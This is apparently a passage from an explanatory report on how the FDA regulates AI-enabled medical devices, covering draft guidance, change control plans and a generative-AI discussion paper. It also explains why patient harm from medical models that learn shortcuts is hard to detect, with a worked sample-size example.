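The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not finalized its main guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. Its January 2025 draft covers what developers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the draft addresses transparency and bias, and that training data must reflect the patients a device is intended for. An earlier FDA agenda listed the final version as a lower priority, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

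The FDA has finished a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan describes in advance how a developer intends to change a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to an approved device doesn't need a further application if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

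This could make it quicker to fix a shortcut after a device is on sale, but it could also introduce a new one, for example if the plan allows retraining on data from additional hospitals. Compton and colleagues found that such data can make a model worse for some patients, and a plan that tracked only average performance might miss the decline.

Neither document requires an explanation method or a shortcut test. The Congressional Research Service describes the 2025 recommendations as nonbinding, and the broader guidance is still a draft. But reviewers could ask for such evidence when assessing a particular device.

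In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) considers how to evaluate devices based on generative AI. It discusses benchmarks and clinical confirmation before a device reaches patients, followed by monitoring in proportion to the risk. The FDA is requesting comments on the paper, which sets no rules.

### Use in hospitals and harm to patients

The evidence that medical models learn shortcuts is much stronger than the evidence that these shortcuts have harmed patients. The audits of the hospital, COVID-19 and chest drain models used stored images and did not follow patients whose doctors had relied on the predictions. In the asthma case, the researchers rejected the neural networks before anyone used them to choose treatments.

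Of these cases, COVID-Net is the closest to actual use, but it is unclear whether the hospitals that installed it used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave and colleagues tested their own trained models rather than the installed one, so their results can't show whether COVID-Net put any patients at risk.

The clinician experiments suggest that a biased model could do considerable harm. But the participants judged written cases and could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. The researchers had also designed the bias to be strong. In real care, doctors may ignore a model, as the emergency physicians seem to have done with COVID-19 predictions, which would limit both the harm from a faulty model and the benefit from a useful one.

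The lack of documented harm is weak evidence of safety, because this kind of harm is hard to detect. When a doctor misses a case of pneumonia after a model gives a reassuring score, the error looks like any other missed diagnosis unless someone records the model's prediction and whether the doctor relied on it.

Even a hospital that kept such records would need a lot of them. Suppose a model is supposed to detect 80% of pneumonia cases but detects only 60% at a new hospital. To have about a four-in-five chance of establishing the difference statistically, the hospital would need roughly 40 confirmed cases, or about 4,000 X-rays if 1% show pneumonia, as in the Indiana data. Someone would also have to check the patients whom the model had cleared, since the missed cases are among them. By then, the model would have missed about 16 cases instead of the expected eight.
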